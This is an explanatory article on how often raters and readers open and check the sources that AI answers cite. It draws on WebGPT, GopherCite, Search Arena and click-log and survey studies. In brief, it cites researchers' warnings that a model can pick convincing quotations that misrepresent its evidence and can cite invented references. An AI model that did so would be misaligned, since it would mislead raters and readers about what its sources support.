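# How Often Human Raters Open and Check the Sources That AI Answers Cite

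## What does it mean for a rater to check a citation?

AI systems that answer questions, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, often search the web before they write and cite the pages they used by linking to them. Readers can use these citations to confirm a claim at its source. So can raters, the paid workers and volunteers who judge AI answers for evaluation or training. A rater's verdict can move a system up or down a public ranking or become training data for the next model, yet raters can often give one without looking at a single source. How often raters look at sources is hard to establish because "checking a citation" covers several different acts, and researchers have measured different ones.

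### Who rates AI answers

Companies that train models hire contractors. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used 10 freelancers from the marketplace Upwork and 46 from the data company Surge AI for WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. The five busiest supplied about half of the data, so their habits strongly influenced what the model learned.

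Academic groups often hire crowd workers, who take short jobs from an online marketplace. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four AI search engines with 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, all of whom had first done well on five sample answers. Other projects build a small team of their own. Four specialist annotators, each interviewed before being hired, worked on *HAGRID* (2023), a dataset of answers with quoted evidence.

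Volunteers do the rating on public comparison sites. A visitor to Search Arena types a question, sees two answers from anonymous systems and votes for one. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 such votes over seven weeks in spring 2025, on a site that drew 11,650 users from 136 countries. They also had three experts judge 100 of the cases again. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Miroyan and colleagues treat the winning answer only as the one that suited the person who asked, not as the correct one.

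Much of the evidence about clicking comes from students and paid survey participants, who belong to none of these groups. Researchers asked them to read AI answers while software recorded their mouse activity. They are more like everyday readers than like contractors who do dozens of comparisons a week, so a figure for one group may not apply to another.

### Two rating tasks

In a preference comparison, a rater sees two answers to one question and picks the better. To turn thousands of such picks into a leaderboard, Miroyan and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for ranking from paired contests. Each system gets a score, and if system A has score a and system B has score b, then

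P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A reward model, trained on raters' verdicts to score answers, can use the same equation. But its neural network computes the score from the question and the answer, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen. In WebGPT, a lead of one point meant that raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. OpenAI then had WebGPT write up to 64 answers to a question and kept the highest-scoring one.

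The equation uses only which answer won, not how the rater chose, so a vote cast after opening every link counts as much as a vote for the tidier layout. WebGPT's contractors had a careful procedure: rate the trustworthiness of the references, mark how well each claim was supported, and only then compare the answers. But for most of the project, the steps before the final comparison were optional nine times out of ten, so a rater could often follow the rules without marking the support for a single claim. Only the final comparison was used in training.

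In a support judgement, the rater must say whether a cited source backs a given claim. Liu and colleagues asked raters to label each citation as giving full, partial or no support and, if it gave any, to copy out the smallest set of sentences from the cited page that supported the claim. A rater who guessed the label would still find it much harder to guess the sentences.

A single rating task can include both kinds of question. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that attached a word-for-word quotation to each answer. Raters marked both answers in a pair as plausible or not and as supported or not, then chose between them. The reward model built from these ratings learned to predict the marks as well as the choice, so the raters' judgments of the evidence affected training separately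 from their choice between answers.

### The five steps of a check

In an invented example, someone asks an AI system whether a new tram line has reduced driving in the town of Marrowby. The system answers, "Car traffic in the town centre fell by 12 per cent in the year after the line opened [1]." The citation links to the council's evaluation of the line, a 140-page PDF. A complete check of the answer has five steps.

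To check a citation, a rater has to notice the link. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) compared nine AI systems as they stood in July 2025. All nine placed references in the running text, and most added a sidebar or footer with further details. The marker in the text may be a web address, an icon or just a number, and a reader absorbed in the text can miss a number.

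The rater then has to open the source. The page may have moved, be behind a paywall, or never have existed. Ouyang and Narechania found invented references and others that led to an error page. Instructions can also prevent raters from opening sources. In one evaluation, which compared WebGPT's answers with answers from Reddit, OpenAI removed WebGPT's citations and told a new group of contractors not to click any web addresses left in the text.

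The rater then has to find the passage. The council's PDF opens at its cover, and a search for "12" returns dates, page numbers and a dozen tables. Menick and colleagues noted this problem with LaMDA, a Google dialogue model that gave only a web address as evidence, so users had to find the passage themselves.

A rater who gets to page 87 will find a table showing that traffic fell by 12 per cent on the two streets with tram lines, but by 4 per cent across the whole centre. The answer gives a figure that appears in the source but applies it to the wrong area. To catch this, the rater has to compare the claim with the table. A rater who stops on seeing "12 per cent" will miss the error despite having opened the source and found the passage.

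*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a test for this step that several later studies adopted. The rater puts "According to" and the source in front of the claim, then asks whether a typical listener would accept the resulting sentence. "According to the council's report, car traffic in the town centre fell by 12 per cent" fails the test. The test is sometimes awkward to apply. In one of the paper's examples, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The rater must add the numbers, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions. *ExpertQA* (2023), a collection of expert-curated questions with sourced answers, also reports that human judgements of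 support draw on unstated knowledge of the world. A rater in an unfamiliar field may lack that knowledge, and may be unable to tell whether two technical terms mean the same thing.

Last, the rater decides whether the source supports the sentence, and the result depends on the study's rules. On a three-level scale, the tram sentence probably earns "partial support", since traffic did fall by that much on some central streets. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) asks raters whether the source fully supports all of the information and takes the majority answer, so the sentence fails there. Rules differ even more for a sentence with two citations that each support half of it. Liu and colleagues count such a sentence as fully supported because the sources cover it together. *HAGRID* requires ample evidence in all the cited quotes, so on a plain reading the sentence would not pass.

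Many raters do not perform all five steps, because the task's designers have done some of them in advance. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation at TREC, a long-running series of contests for search technology. Trained judges received a sentence together with the cited passage, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, so they did not have to notice the citation, open the source or find the passage. To save money, the researchers showed them only the first passage cited for each sentence. GopherCite's raters also started with the comparison, because they were given a quotation.

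A rater who reads only an extract cannot see the text around it. A system that quoted the Marrowby report up to "fell by 12 per cent" and left out the names of the two streets would pass the check. Menick and colleagues and Nakano and colleagues both warn that a model can pick out convincing quotations that misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

### Supported is not the same as true

Even a perfect check only establishes whether the source supports the claim, and the source itself may be wrong, humorous or fictional. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. It also answered that firemen burn houses that contain controversial books, citing a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

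Menick and colleagues compared how often answers were supported with how often they were true, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters who saw each answer with its quotation found 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported. When raters judged the same answers without the quotation, against a list of correct and incorrect replies, they rated only 22.2% as truthful and informative. The raters' comments suggest that they knew the strange claims were false. The format is part of the problem, because hardly anyone publishes a page saying that Red Bull does not make wings grow, which leaves little to quote in support of a true answer.

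A claim can also be true even though its citation doesn't support it. "The Pope is Catholic" is true, but a link to the opening hours of the Vatican Museums wouldn't support it. Liu and colleagues use the statement "The Pope is Catholic" to argue that systems should give a source for every statement about the outside world, since what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. WebGPT's contractors followed a looser rule that let them count common knowledge as supported. A rater who already knows that a claim is true can therefore judge the claim correctly without checking its citation.

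Researchers still ask whether a source supports a claim because that question is easier to answer. Nakano and colleagues did not require their contractors to do independent research because it would be difficult and subjective, whereas it is fairly easy to specify how to compare a claim with a source. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures.

### What a log can record

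When a task doesn't require raters to copy sentences from a source, the evidence that they checked it is mostly mouse activity. Hovering, or resting the cursor on a citation, may reveal the source's address or a short preview. The address can help a rater spot an irrelevant site, but it cannot confirm a claim such as traffic falling by 12 per cent. Raters can also hover by accident. Ouyang and Narechania logged hovers and clicks separately for 12 undergraduates and found more hovers than clicks, so a study that counts hovers as checks will report more checking than one that counts clicks. They add that the cursor is an imperfect guide to attention and suggest eye-tracking.

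A click shows that somebody opened the page or tried to. Time on the page suggests reading, though a tab can stay open while nobody is reading it. Logs can also miss real checks. A rater who searches for the claim and reads three other sites has tested it more thoroughly than most, but leaves no click on the citation.

Spending more time and clicking more does not show that a person compared an answer's claims with its sources. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, reports that participants who saw references spent longer on their first task and clicked more on its page than participants who saw none. If they had been inspecting the links, those whose first answer contained invalid references should have trusted it less, but the analysis found no significant difference. Some participants may have noticed a bad link and trusted the answer no less, which the trust scores would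 not reveal.

### Per answer, per citation or per person

A check rate also depends on whether it is calculated per answer or per participant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had participants from the survey site Prolific each ask a chatbot ten questions. Some saw one citation per answer and others saw five. The citations were numerals that showed a web address under the cursor, and a mouse action on one counted as a check. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.77%), but 83 of the 197 participants (42.1%) checked at least once.

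The share of participants who check at least once rises with the length of the session. If every participant had checked each answer with the same independent probability of 9.77%, about 64% would have checked at least once in ten answers (1 − (1 − 0.0977)^10). The actual share was 42.1%, so the checks were concentrated in a minority who checked repeatedly, while more than half never did.

The rate is lower when counted per citation instead of per answer. The sizes of the two groups imply that participants saw roughly 6,000 citations, and if they looked at one in each answer they checked, the rate per citation was about 3%. This rate also depends on how many citations the system gives. Ouyang and Narechania counted an average of 9.5 references per answer from ChatGPT and 2.1 from DeepSeek, so a reader who opens one link per answer checks about a tenth of ChatGPT's citations and nearly half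 of DeepSeek's.

For training, the rate per answer matters most, because a reward model learns from one verdict at a time. A rater who opens a single link in a session of ten comparisons counts as someone who checks sources in the per-person rate, but reached nine of the ten verdicts without checking any. Even the tenth is doubtful if the rater checked only one answer of the pair, because they were comparing a claim they had checked with one they had taken on trust.

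## How often do people open the sources an AI answer cites?

Measured rates range from 1% to 64%, and none comes from people who rate AI answers for a living. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports the lowest rate, for people searching Google on their own devices. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports the highest, for 16 volunteers who thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang's *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a rate nearly as high in one group of people answering medical questions. The researchers counted different actions, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

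| Source | Whose behaviour | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 900 US adults using Google | Click on a source in the AI summary, per page visit | 1% |
| Ding and colleagues | 197 paid survey participants | Cursor over a citation, per answer | 9.8% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students using ChatGPT | Click on a reference | about 12% |
| Kim and colleagues, experiment | 308 paid survey participants | Click on at least one source, per answer | 25.8% |
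| Villavicencio and colleagues, uncertainty shown for each reasoning step | 48 paid survey participants | Click on a link, per question | 31.8% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, no uncertainty shown | 48 paid survey participants | Click on a link, per question | 55.7% |
| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud study | 16 volunteers | Sources checked, per task in which ChatGPT gave any | 63.8% |

### Searching Google

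*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports on 900 adults from a standing survey panel who had installed software that recorded every web address they visited. In March 2025 they made 91,121 visits to Google search pages. In April the researchers repeated the searches to find which pages had an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places above its results. About 18% of the searches produced one, typically 67 words long.

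The researchers counted a click on a source when the next address in a person's record matched one of the first three sources in the summary. Such clicks followed 1% of visits to pages with a summary. If summaries were as common per visit as per search, the whole panel clicked on a source about 160 times in the month.

This method could miss clicks. The researchers collected only the first three sources in each summary, though most summaries cited three or more and readers could press "Show all" to see the rest. On a phone, a summary might show no sources until the reader expanded it. Google may also have rewritten some summaries between March and April and dropped a page somebody had opened. The method could also overcount clicks, because when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, the researchers credited the click to the summary. The true rate could well be higher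 than 1%, though people rarely clicked even on the links the researchers could match.

People don't often click on the other links on a search page either. Panel members opened an ordinary result after 15% of visits to pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They were also more likely to end the browsing session when there was a summary (26% of visits, against 16%). Some people who opened an ordinary result may have been checking the summary against it, but a log of addresses doesn't show why anyone opened them. People clicked on a cited source in another 1% of visits, so about nine in ten visits to pages with a summary led to none of the pages that the researchers could match.

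In a 2026 paper, Chapekis and colleagues reanalysed the March 2025 logs to check whether the drop from 15% to 8% could be explained by the kinds of searches that produce summaries. Pew Research Center had found summaries on 60% of searches that began with a question word, but on only 8% of searches of one or two words, and people who ask a question may click less whatever Google shows them. After the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of each search, and for each person's general tendency to click, the odds of opening an ordinary result were still roughly half as high when a summary appeared. They make no causal claim, because nobody had assigned the summaries at random, and the logs can't show whether habits have changed since March 2025.

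### What people say they do

Survey results are very different. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI answers in their searches said they always or often clicked on the links, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did. The polling firm YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including the US, in June and July 2025.

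These answers are hard to reconcile with the logs. Even if "often" meant clicking on a source in only one answer in ten, the clicks of people who chose "always" or "often" would alone produce an overall click rate of about 3%, three times the rate for the whole Google panel. This assumes that they search about as much as everyone else.

Tobitt (2025), in *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview*, describes an even sharper mismatch. In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults for a marketing agency, 13.3% said they clicked on a website link every time they read an AI Overview, and 30.5% said they often did. The question covered any link in the search results, so the fair comparison is with the 9% of visits after which panel members opened either a cited source or an ordinary result. The "every time" group alone would exceed that figure.

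Part of the gap arises because one figure counts people and the other counts visits. Someone who opens a source in one of their hundred searches a week can honestly answer "sometimes". People may also overstate how often they check because they remember the times they did more clearly than the many times they didn't, or because they want to seem careful.

Survey figures for chatbots also depend on which respondents are counted. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 42% of people who get news from standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini said they always or often click through to the original sources, according to Press Gazette. The share ranged from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The Decoder gives the figure as 4% because it counts all respondents in the 27 markets, most of whom don't use chatbots for news. The two figures are consistent if about a tenth of all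 respondents get news from chatbots.

In the same survey, 44% of chatbot users who clicked through said they wanted to verify facts, and 43% said they wanted to check the source. People who arrived from search engines or social media gave those reasons much less often. So chatbot links may get fewer clicks, but a larger share of those clicks may be real checks. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites a lower self-reported rate from an Ipsos study in Britain, where one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. The study was launched by a publishers' association whose members lose money when readers don't click.

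### Why people click more in experiments

Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues typed in any question they liked, much as people do with a search engine, then read a reply of at most three sentences and rated how much they trusted it. Their check rate was just under 10%, but this counts hovering over a citation as a check, so the share of answers for which they opened a source was probably smaller.

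In Ouyang and Narechania's study, 12 students using ChatGPT hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. If hovers had led to clicks in the same proportion in the other experiment, participants would have opened a source for about 5% of answers.

The students' task was closer to a rater's. Ouyang and Narechania told them to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, but gave them no instructions about references. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% for all nine systems, though ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention. The students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even on systems with poor references, and mostly gave satisfaction scores above 4 out of 5. The study had only twelve undergraduates, and it's unclear from the main paper whether the rates are per answer or per reference. Still, the result suggests that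 telling people to judge accuracy isn't enough to make them open sources.

Kim and colleagues gave people more reason to click in their online experiment. They drafted 32 factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They tested the questions on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI system whose replies the researchers had prepared.

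Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half came with three links, written out as full web addresses under the reply. The researchers told participants they could click the links but asked them not to search the web. Few people could have answered from memory, so the links were the obvious way to find out. Participants clicked at least one link in 318 of 1,232 cases.

Villavicencio and colleagues went further in encouraging participants to check. Participants answered eight difficult medical questions, each shown with a reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Half of the replies were wrong. The page offered links from the reply and a Google search panel. For each question, participants also had to mark whether they had relied on the AI, the links or a search, so by the second question they could have guessed that the researchers were interested in checking.

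The group that saw no information about uncertainty clicked on links for 55.7% of questions and ran web searches for 34.2%. Both figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the first has a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 66% because the group had only 48 people. The authors suggest that the prominent tools may have drawn attention to verification. They also mention that medical questions are serious and that the public knows chatbots make things up. Several participants recalled getting wrong answers from chatbots before.

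Being watched is a weaker explanation than it first seems, because members of the Google panel had also agreed to be tracked and hardly ever clicked on a cited source. But software that runs in the background for a month is much easier to forget than a researcher on a video call. Kim and colleagues warn that thinking aloud can change how people behave, and they give the 63.8% in their own think-aloud study as an example.

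The 63.8% also counts only tasks in which participants received sources. When the study took place in June 2024, ChatGPT usually gave sources only if the user asked. In the first round, participants received sources in 17 of 48 tasks. The researchers then showed them sample prompts, including one that asked for supporting sources, and had them repeat the tasks. In the second round, participants received sources in 30 tasks. Across both rounds, they checked the sources in 30 of the 47 cases. People who have just asked for a source are likely to look at it, whether or not anyone is watching.

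Screening probably raised the rates too. Both online experiments used only Prolific participants with an approval rating of at least 95% on earlier work. Kim and colleagues then excluded just 12 of 320 people. Villavicencio and colleagues also required a degree and experience with language models, and excluded 83 of 275 people for failing screening or attention checks. People who fail an attention check may well ignore links too. If none of the 83 would ever have clicked, and they had been spread evenly across the groups, the 55.7% would fall to about 39%, still well above 25.8%. The exclusions therefore can't explain the whole gap, though the degree requirement may explain some of the rest.

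The effect of question difficulty is harder to assess. A person who already knows the answer has little reason to open a page, and both online experiments used questions that most people couldn't answer. But those experiments also had prominent links and instructions about using them, and none of these researchers varied difficulty while keeping everything else the same. Ding and colleagues compared political, factual and complex questions with the rest and found no significant difference in how often participants checked. ChatGPT labeled the questions, and its labels didn't measure whether the participant knew the answer.

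Participants in these experiments clicked about as often when the answer was right as when it was wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, they clicked in 26.6% of cases when Theta was right and in 25.0% when it was wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues also found no significant difference in the group that saw no uncertainty information. Participants had to decide whether to open a source before they knew whether it would contradict the answer, and the text contained few clues.

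### When the answer seems to explain itself

Some of Theta's replies gave only an answer, and others added a paragraph of explanation. Participants clicked sources slightly less often when the reply included an explanation. For correct answers, the click rate was 25.0% with an explanation and 28.2% without one. For wrong answers, it was 22.1% with an explanation and 27.9% without one. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086), so on its own it is only weak evidence that fuller answers make people less likely to look at the sources.

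The medical experiment provides stronger evidence. Villavicencio and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups, three of which were shown the model's uncertainty. One group saw a single score for the whole reply. Another saw individual words shaded red, darker where the model's uncertainty was higher. The third saw a diagram that split the reply into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score.

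Participants who saw the diagram clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty information. They also searched the web less, for 24.7% of questions compared with 34.2%. The single score and the shaded words did not significantly reduce link clicks or web searches. Random assignment makes the diagram a plausible cause of the drop, but it both added numbers and laid out the reasoning in a new way, and either change could have satisfied people enough that they checked less.

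The authors think participants relied on the diagram to check answers instead of verifying them outside the tool. One participant who hadn't verified the answers explained that the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". The scores in the diagram came from the same model that had written the reply, and models are often overconfident.

People who saw the diagram agreed with the AI's answer about as often as the group without uncertainty information (66.9% versus 67.4%) and were right about as often (64.6% versus 65.7%). But they looked at fewer sources, even though they were less confident in their own answers.

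### People who always click and people who never do

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 participants each saw four answers with links and clicked on at least one link for 26% of the answers on average. Few participants were close to this average. 189 never clicked on a link, while 45 clicked on at least one for all four answers. Another 33 clicked for one answer, 18 for two and 23 for three. The 45 who always clicked were 15% of the participants but accounted for 180 of the 318 cases in which a participant clicked on a link for an answer, or 57%.

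Chance alone is very unlikely to produce this split. If every participant had an independent 25.8% chance of clicking each time, about 93 people would never have clicked (308 × 0.742^4), and only one or two would have clicked every time (308 × 0.258^4). Most participants seem to have started with a habit, or formed one early, and kept to it.

People differ in a similar way when they use Google. In the regression by Chapekis and colleagues, the tendency to open an ordinary result varies between people with a standard deviation of 1.614 in log-odds. Someone one standard deviation above the average therefore has about five times the average person's odds of clicking (e^1.614 ≈ 5). That is a much bigger difference than the halving that went with an AI summary, which suggests that who is searching matters more than whether a summary appears. The model covers only ordinary results, because clicks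 on the summary's own sources were so rare.

It isn't clear who checks citations habitually. Ding and colleagues found more checking among men, political liberals and people living in cities, but they hesitate to read much into this because the sample was so small. The number of citations made a larger difference. Among participants who saw one citation per answer, 24 of 96 checked at least once during the session, compared with 59 of 101 among those who saw five. Five citations offer more to be curious about, but they also make it more likely that the cursor lands on one by accident.

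Ding and colleagues found no decline in checking over the ten questions, though they had expected fatigue or growing trust in the chatbot to reduce it. The median session lasted only 17 minutes, so this result is a poor guide to how people behave after hours of similar work.

People who don't usually check sources may also do so when a task encourages it. In the medical experiment, Villavicencio and colleagues found that only 21 of the 144 participants who saw some form of uncertainty information did not verify the replies. Twelve of those 21 were in the group with the diagram. By contrast, 61% of the participants in Theta's experiment never clicked on a link. The comparison is loose because the medical participants had passed stricter screening and could verify a reply with a web search as well as a link. Still, it seems unlikely that the medical experiment just happened to include so few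 people who never check.

### Checking and trust

Citations can affect how people judge an answer even if no one opens them. Ding and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.73 for replies without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

After ChatGPT had finished a reply, the researchers searched Google for relevant pages and attached the top results as what they call valid citations, so these pages weren't the sources of the answer. Other participants saw random citations, with addresses taken from earlier participants' questions, so the linked pages might have been unrelated to the reply.

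In a regression that controlled for demographics, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but that gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. Replies with random citations therefore scored about 0.13 points higher than replies with none. The paper's abstract presents this as an increase in trust even when the citations were random, but the gain is small, and the two coefficients alone don't show that it differs from zero. The researchers did directly compare replies whose random citations participants had checked, which averaged 7.55, with replies that had no citations, which averaged 7.73. The difference was not significant.

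Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Doubt may have led them to check, or what they found may have lowered their trust, and the analysis can't separate the two. The lower trust didn't last, and people who had looked at a random citation trusted the next few answers about as much as before, even though the address they had seen had nothing to do with their question.

The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey seems to show the opposite. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of people who distrusted the answers. PPC Land takes this to mean that people use the links more to find further information than to check the answer.

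Both findings can be true, because one comes from comparing answers and the other from comparing people. Someone who likes AI search may often follow its links out of interest, and still check a reply that seems odd. Someone who distrusts AI answers may scroll past them to the ordinary results. So a click rate doesn't show whether people believe what they read.

### Do people who click get more answers right?

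Kim and colleagues report that participants answered correctly more often when they clicked on Theta's sources. When Theta was wrong, participants were correct in 37.0% of cases with a click and 24.2% without. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Participants also spent longer on a question when they clicked, an average of 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08.

This is a correlation, because participants chose whether to click. Those who clicked every time may be more careful readers who would have done better even without links. They also have a large influence on the comparison, since 45 people supplied more than half of the cases with a click. Kim and colleagues treated each case as independent here, although their main analysis adjusted for individual participants. This makes the difference look more certain than it is.

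Participants gave lower marks for justification to replies whose sources they had opened. The researchers mention two possible explanations: participants may have marked the reply down after reading the source, or they may have clicked because they already doubted the reply. A person who doubts a wrong answer is more likely to reject it, even without finding anything in the source.

Comparing answers with and without sources is safer, because the researchers assigned the sources at random. When Theta was wrong, participants were right 19.5% of the time without sources and about 27% of the time with them, counting both those who clicked and those who didn't. So offering sources helped, but this doesn't measure the effect of clicking, since sources can influence people who never open them. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer because it had no sources.

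A rough calculation suggests that sources also changed the answers of some people who didn't click on them. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants clicked in a quarter of cases. If sources helped only through clicking, accuracy in those cases would have to rise by about 32 points to produce the overall gain of 8 points. The people who clicked would then have been right only about 5% of the time without sources, far below the average of 19.5%.

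Opening a source often didn't stop people from accepting a wrong answer. All of Theta's links led to real, relevant pages, and the researchers found that the pages tended to be accurate. But participants who clicked ended up with Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time. The think-aloud volunteers did better, but they still agreed with a wrong answer from ChatGPT in 4 of the 30 cases in which they checked sources.

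## Do the raters whose votes rank and train models check citations?

The click rates measured so far come from everyday readers and study participants. Raters might check more, since judging the answer is their whole task, or less, since many of them didn't ask the question and may not care about the answer. Measuring this directly would require a log of the sources each rater opened before each verdict. The papers behind Search Arena and a similar site for scientists instead describe records of the question, the two answers and the vote. Researchers have looked for signs of checking in those votes, mainly by testing whether an answer loses when its citations don't support its claims. For contractors who work for AI companies, the evidence is more basic and consists of descriptions of what was on their screens and what instructions they followed.

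### What contractors had in front of them

WebGPT's contractors could do much of the work of checking citations without opening the sources. While the model browsed, it could quote an extract from a page, and the software saved the extract with the page's title and domain name. Nakano and colleagues gave contractors each answer together with its extracts. One published answer, a single paragraph on why people treat certain words as "bad", cites two extracts from the same page on Vermont Public Radio's website. A contractor who compared those extracts with the answer would have tested its claims against the evidence, but a click log would not have recorded the check.

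For a task like this, a low opening rate would mean only that contractors rarely looked at the rest of the page, where they might have found that an extract was misleading. They could still have checked citations by reading the extracts. Nakano and colleagues stressed in their instructions that answers should be relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references. A contractor who took this seriously had good reason to read the extracts, but the final verdict was only "better", "worse" or "equally good". Around 16,000 of these verdicts were used to train the final reward models.

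Contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to Reddit's 69% of the time, but they saw WebGPT's answers without citations and were told not to click links. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on clicking could have biased the contractors against Reddit answers that contained links. The 69% therefore shows how the answers compared as texts, not which had better evidence.

GopherCite's raters also worked from quotations. They had a stronger reason to read the evidence because they had to judge whether it supported the answer, but they too could do so without leaving the rating screen.

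Voters on public comparison sites have less help. Visitors to Search Arena saw two answers with clickable citations and an expandable list of links, but had to open a link to read the source. They could vote at any point in the conversation. They first had to accept terms of service that covered privacy, offensive content and misuse of the site, but not how to judge an answer.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, observe that instructions for preference comparisons tend to leave the criteria open, even for expert raters. The people collecting the data often think they shouldn't tell experts what to consider, so they leave the reward model to infer the criteria from the raters' verdicts. Hou and colleagues also searched widely for public datasets with cited answers, several answers to each question and clear human preferences, but found only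 two that met their needs, both about scientific questions. Many other datasets that should have contained citations didn't.

### How votes could reveal checking

Suppose two answers about the invented tram line in Marrowby make the same claims. The first cites ten sources, each of which supports the claim it is attached to. The second cites the same ten plus five irrelevant old timetables. A voter who opens none of the sources may take the longer list as a sign of better research, while one who opens the timetables will ignore them or hold them against the answer. Over thousands of votes, irrelevant citations should help an answer if few voters check sources, and should hurt it, or at least not help, if many do.

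To test for such effects on Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − γd)).

The scores of the two systems are still a and b. The new term d is the difference between their answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, on a standardised scale. The fitting procedure estimates the coefficient γ together with the scores. If γ is positive, answers with more of the feature win more often than the systems' strength alone would predict.

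The coefficient γ for the number of citations was 0.209. Between two equally strong systems, an answer that leads by one unit on the standardised citation scale should win about 55% of the time. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, so a one-unit lead in length gives an answer about a 58% chance of winning.

The link between citations and winning was strongest when people asked for analysis. It wasn't significant when they asked for guidance, such as help with debugging. This may be because people can test advice themselves, but have little besides the citations to help them judge an analysis of a market or an election.

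### Did voters notice irrelevant citations?

Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the sources supported the claims. They took around 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request, 780 in all, and downloaded more than 20,000 cited pages. A Gemini model split the answers into claims, each paired with its citation, and labelled every source as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Human experts reviewed some of the labels.

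Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting ones had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, and that the mere presence of a citation may influence them.

The first two coefficients are about what one would expect if hardly anyone checked. For a crude estimate, suppose an irrelevant citation earns full credit from voters who don't check it and none from those who do. The coefficients would then imply that voters checked about 7% of irrelevant citations (1 − 0.27/0.29), which is close to some of the click rates for ordinary readers.

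But 780 conversations are far too few to support such a precise figure. Even in the best case, the margin of error is about ±0.14 for each coefficient and about ±0.2 for the gap between them. The true gap could be ten times the 0.02 that the researchers found, in which case, by the same calculation, voters could have checked well over half of the irrelevant citations. The result gives no sign that voters preferred supporting citations, but it is weak evidence that they didn't.

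The coefficients are also standardised, so two nearly equal coefficients can correspond to very different advantages per citation. If two answers typically differed by six supporting citations but only two irrelevant ones, each irrelevant citation would be associated with almost three times as large an advantage as each supporting one (0.27/2 against 0.29/6). If irrelevant citations varied more than supporting ones, each irrelevant citation would be associated with the smaller advantage.

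Voters could also have checked sources and still produced similar coefficients. A voter who finds that a citation leads to the wrong page may still prefer the answer if the claim is true and useful. Both coefficients may also partly reflect length. Search Arena's voters liked long answers, which tend to contain more claims and so more citations of every kind. Miroyan and colleagues don't mention controlling for length when they compare supporting and irrelevant citations.

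Some errors labeled "irrelevant" are easy to miss. When the researchers inspected cases with this label, they found sources only loosely related to the claim, connections the model had invented, and inferences that departed subtly from the source. The original Marrowby answer has an error of this last kind, which a voter could miss even with the right page open. Any mistakes in Gemini's labels would also mix the two groups and bring their coefficients closer together.

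If voters never opened sources, a citation that contradicts its claim should help an answer as much as any other citation, because the two would look the same to them. The regression didn't find that effect. Some voters may have noticed the contradictions, or they may have known the claims were wrong without opening the sources. There may also have been too few contradictions for the regression to detect an effect.

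### Answers built on sources can read better

An answer with more citations may also contain more of what voters want. Miroyan and colleagues compared the same Gemini model with and without web search on Text Arena, a sister site where people don't expect the models to search the web. They turned off citations in the version with search, so voters had no sources to count or open.

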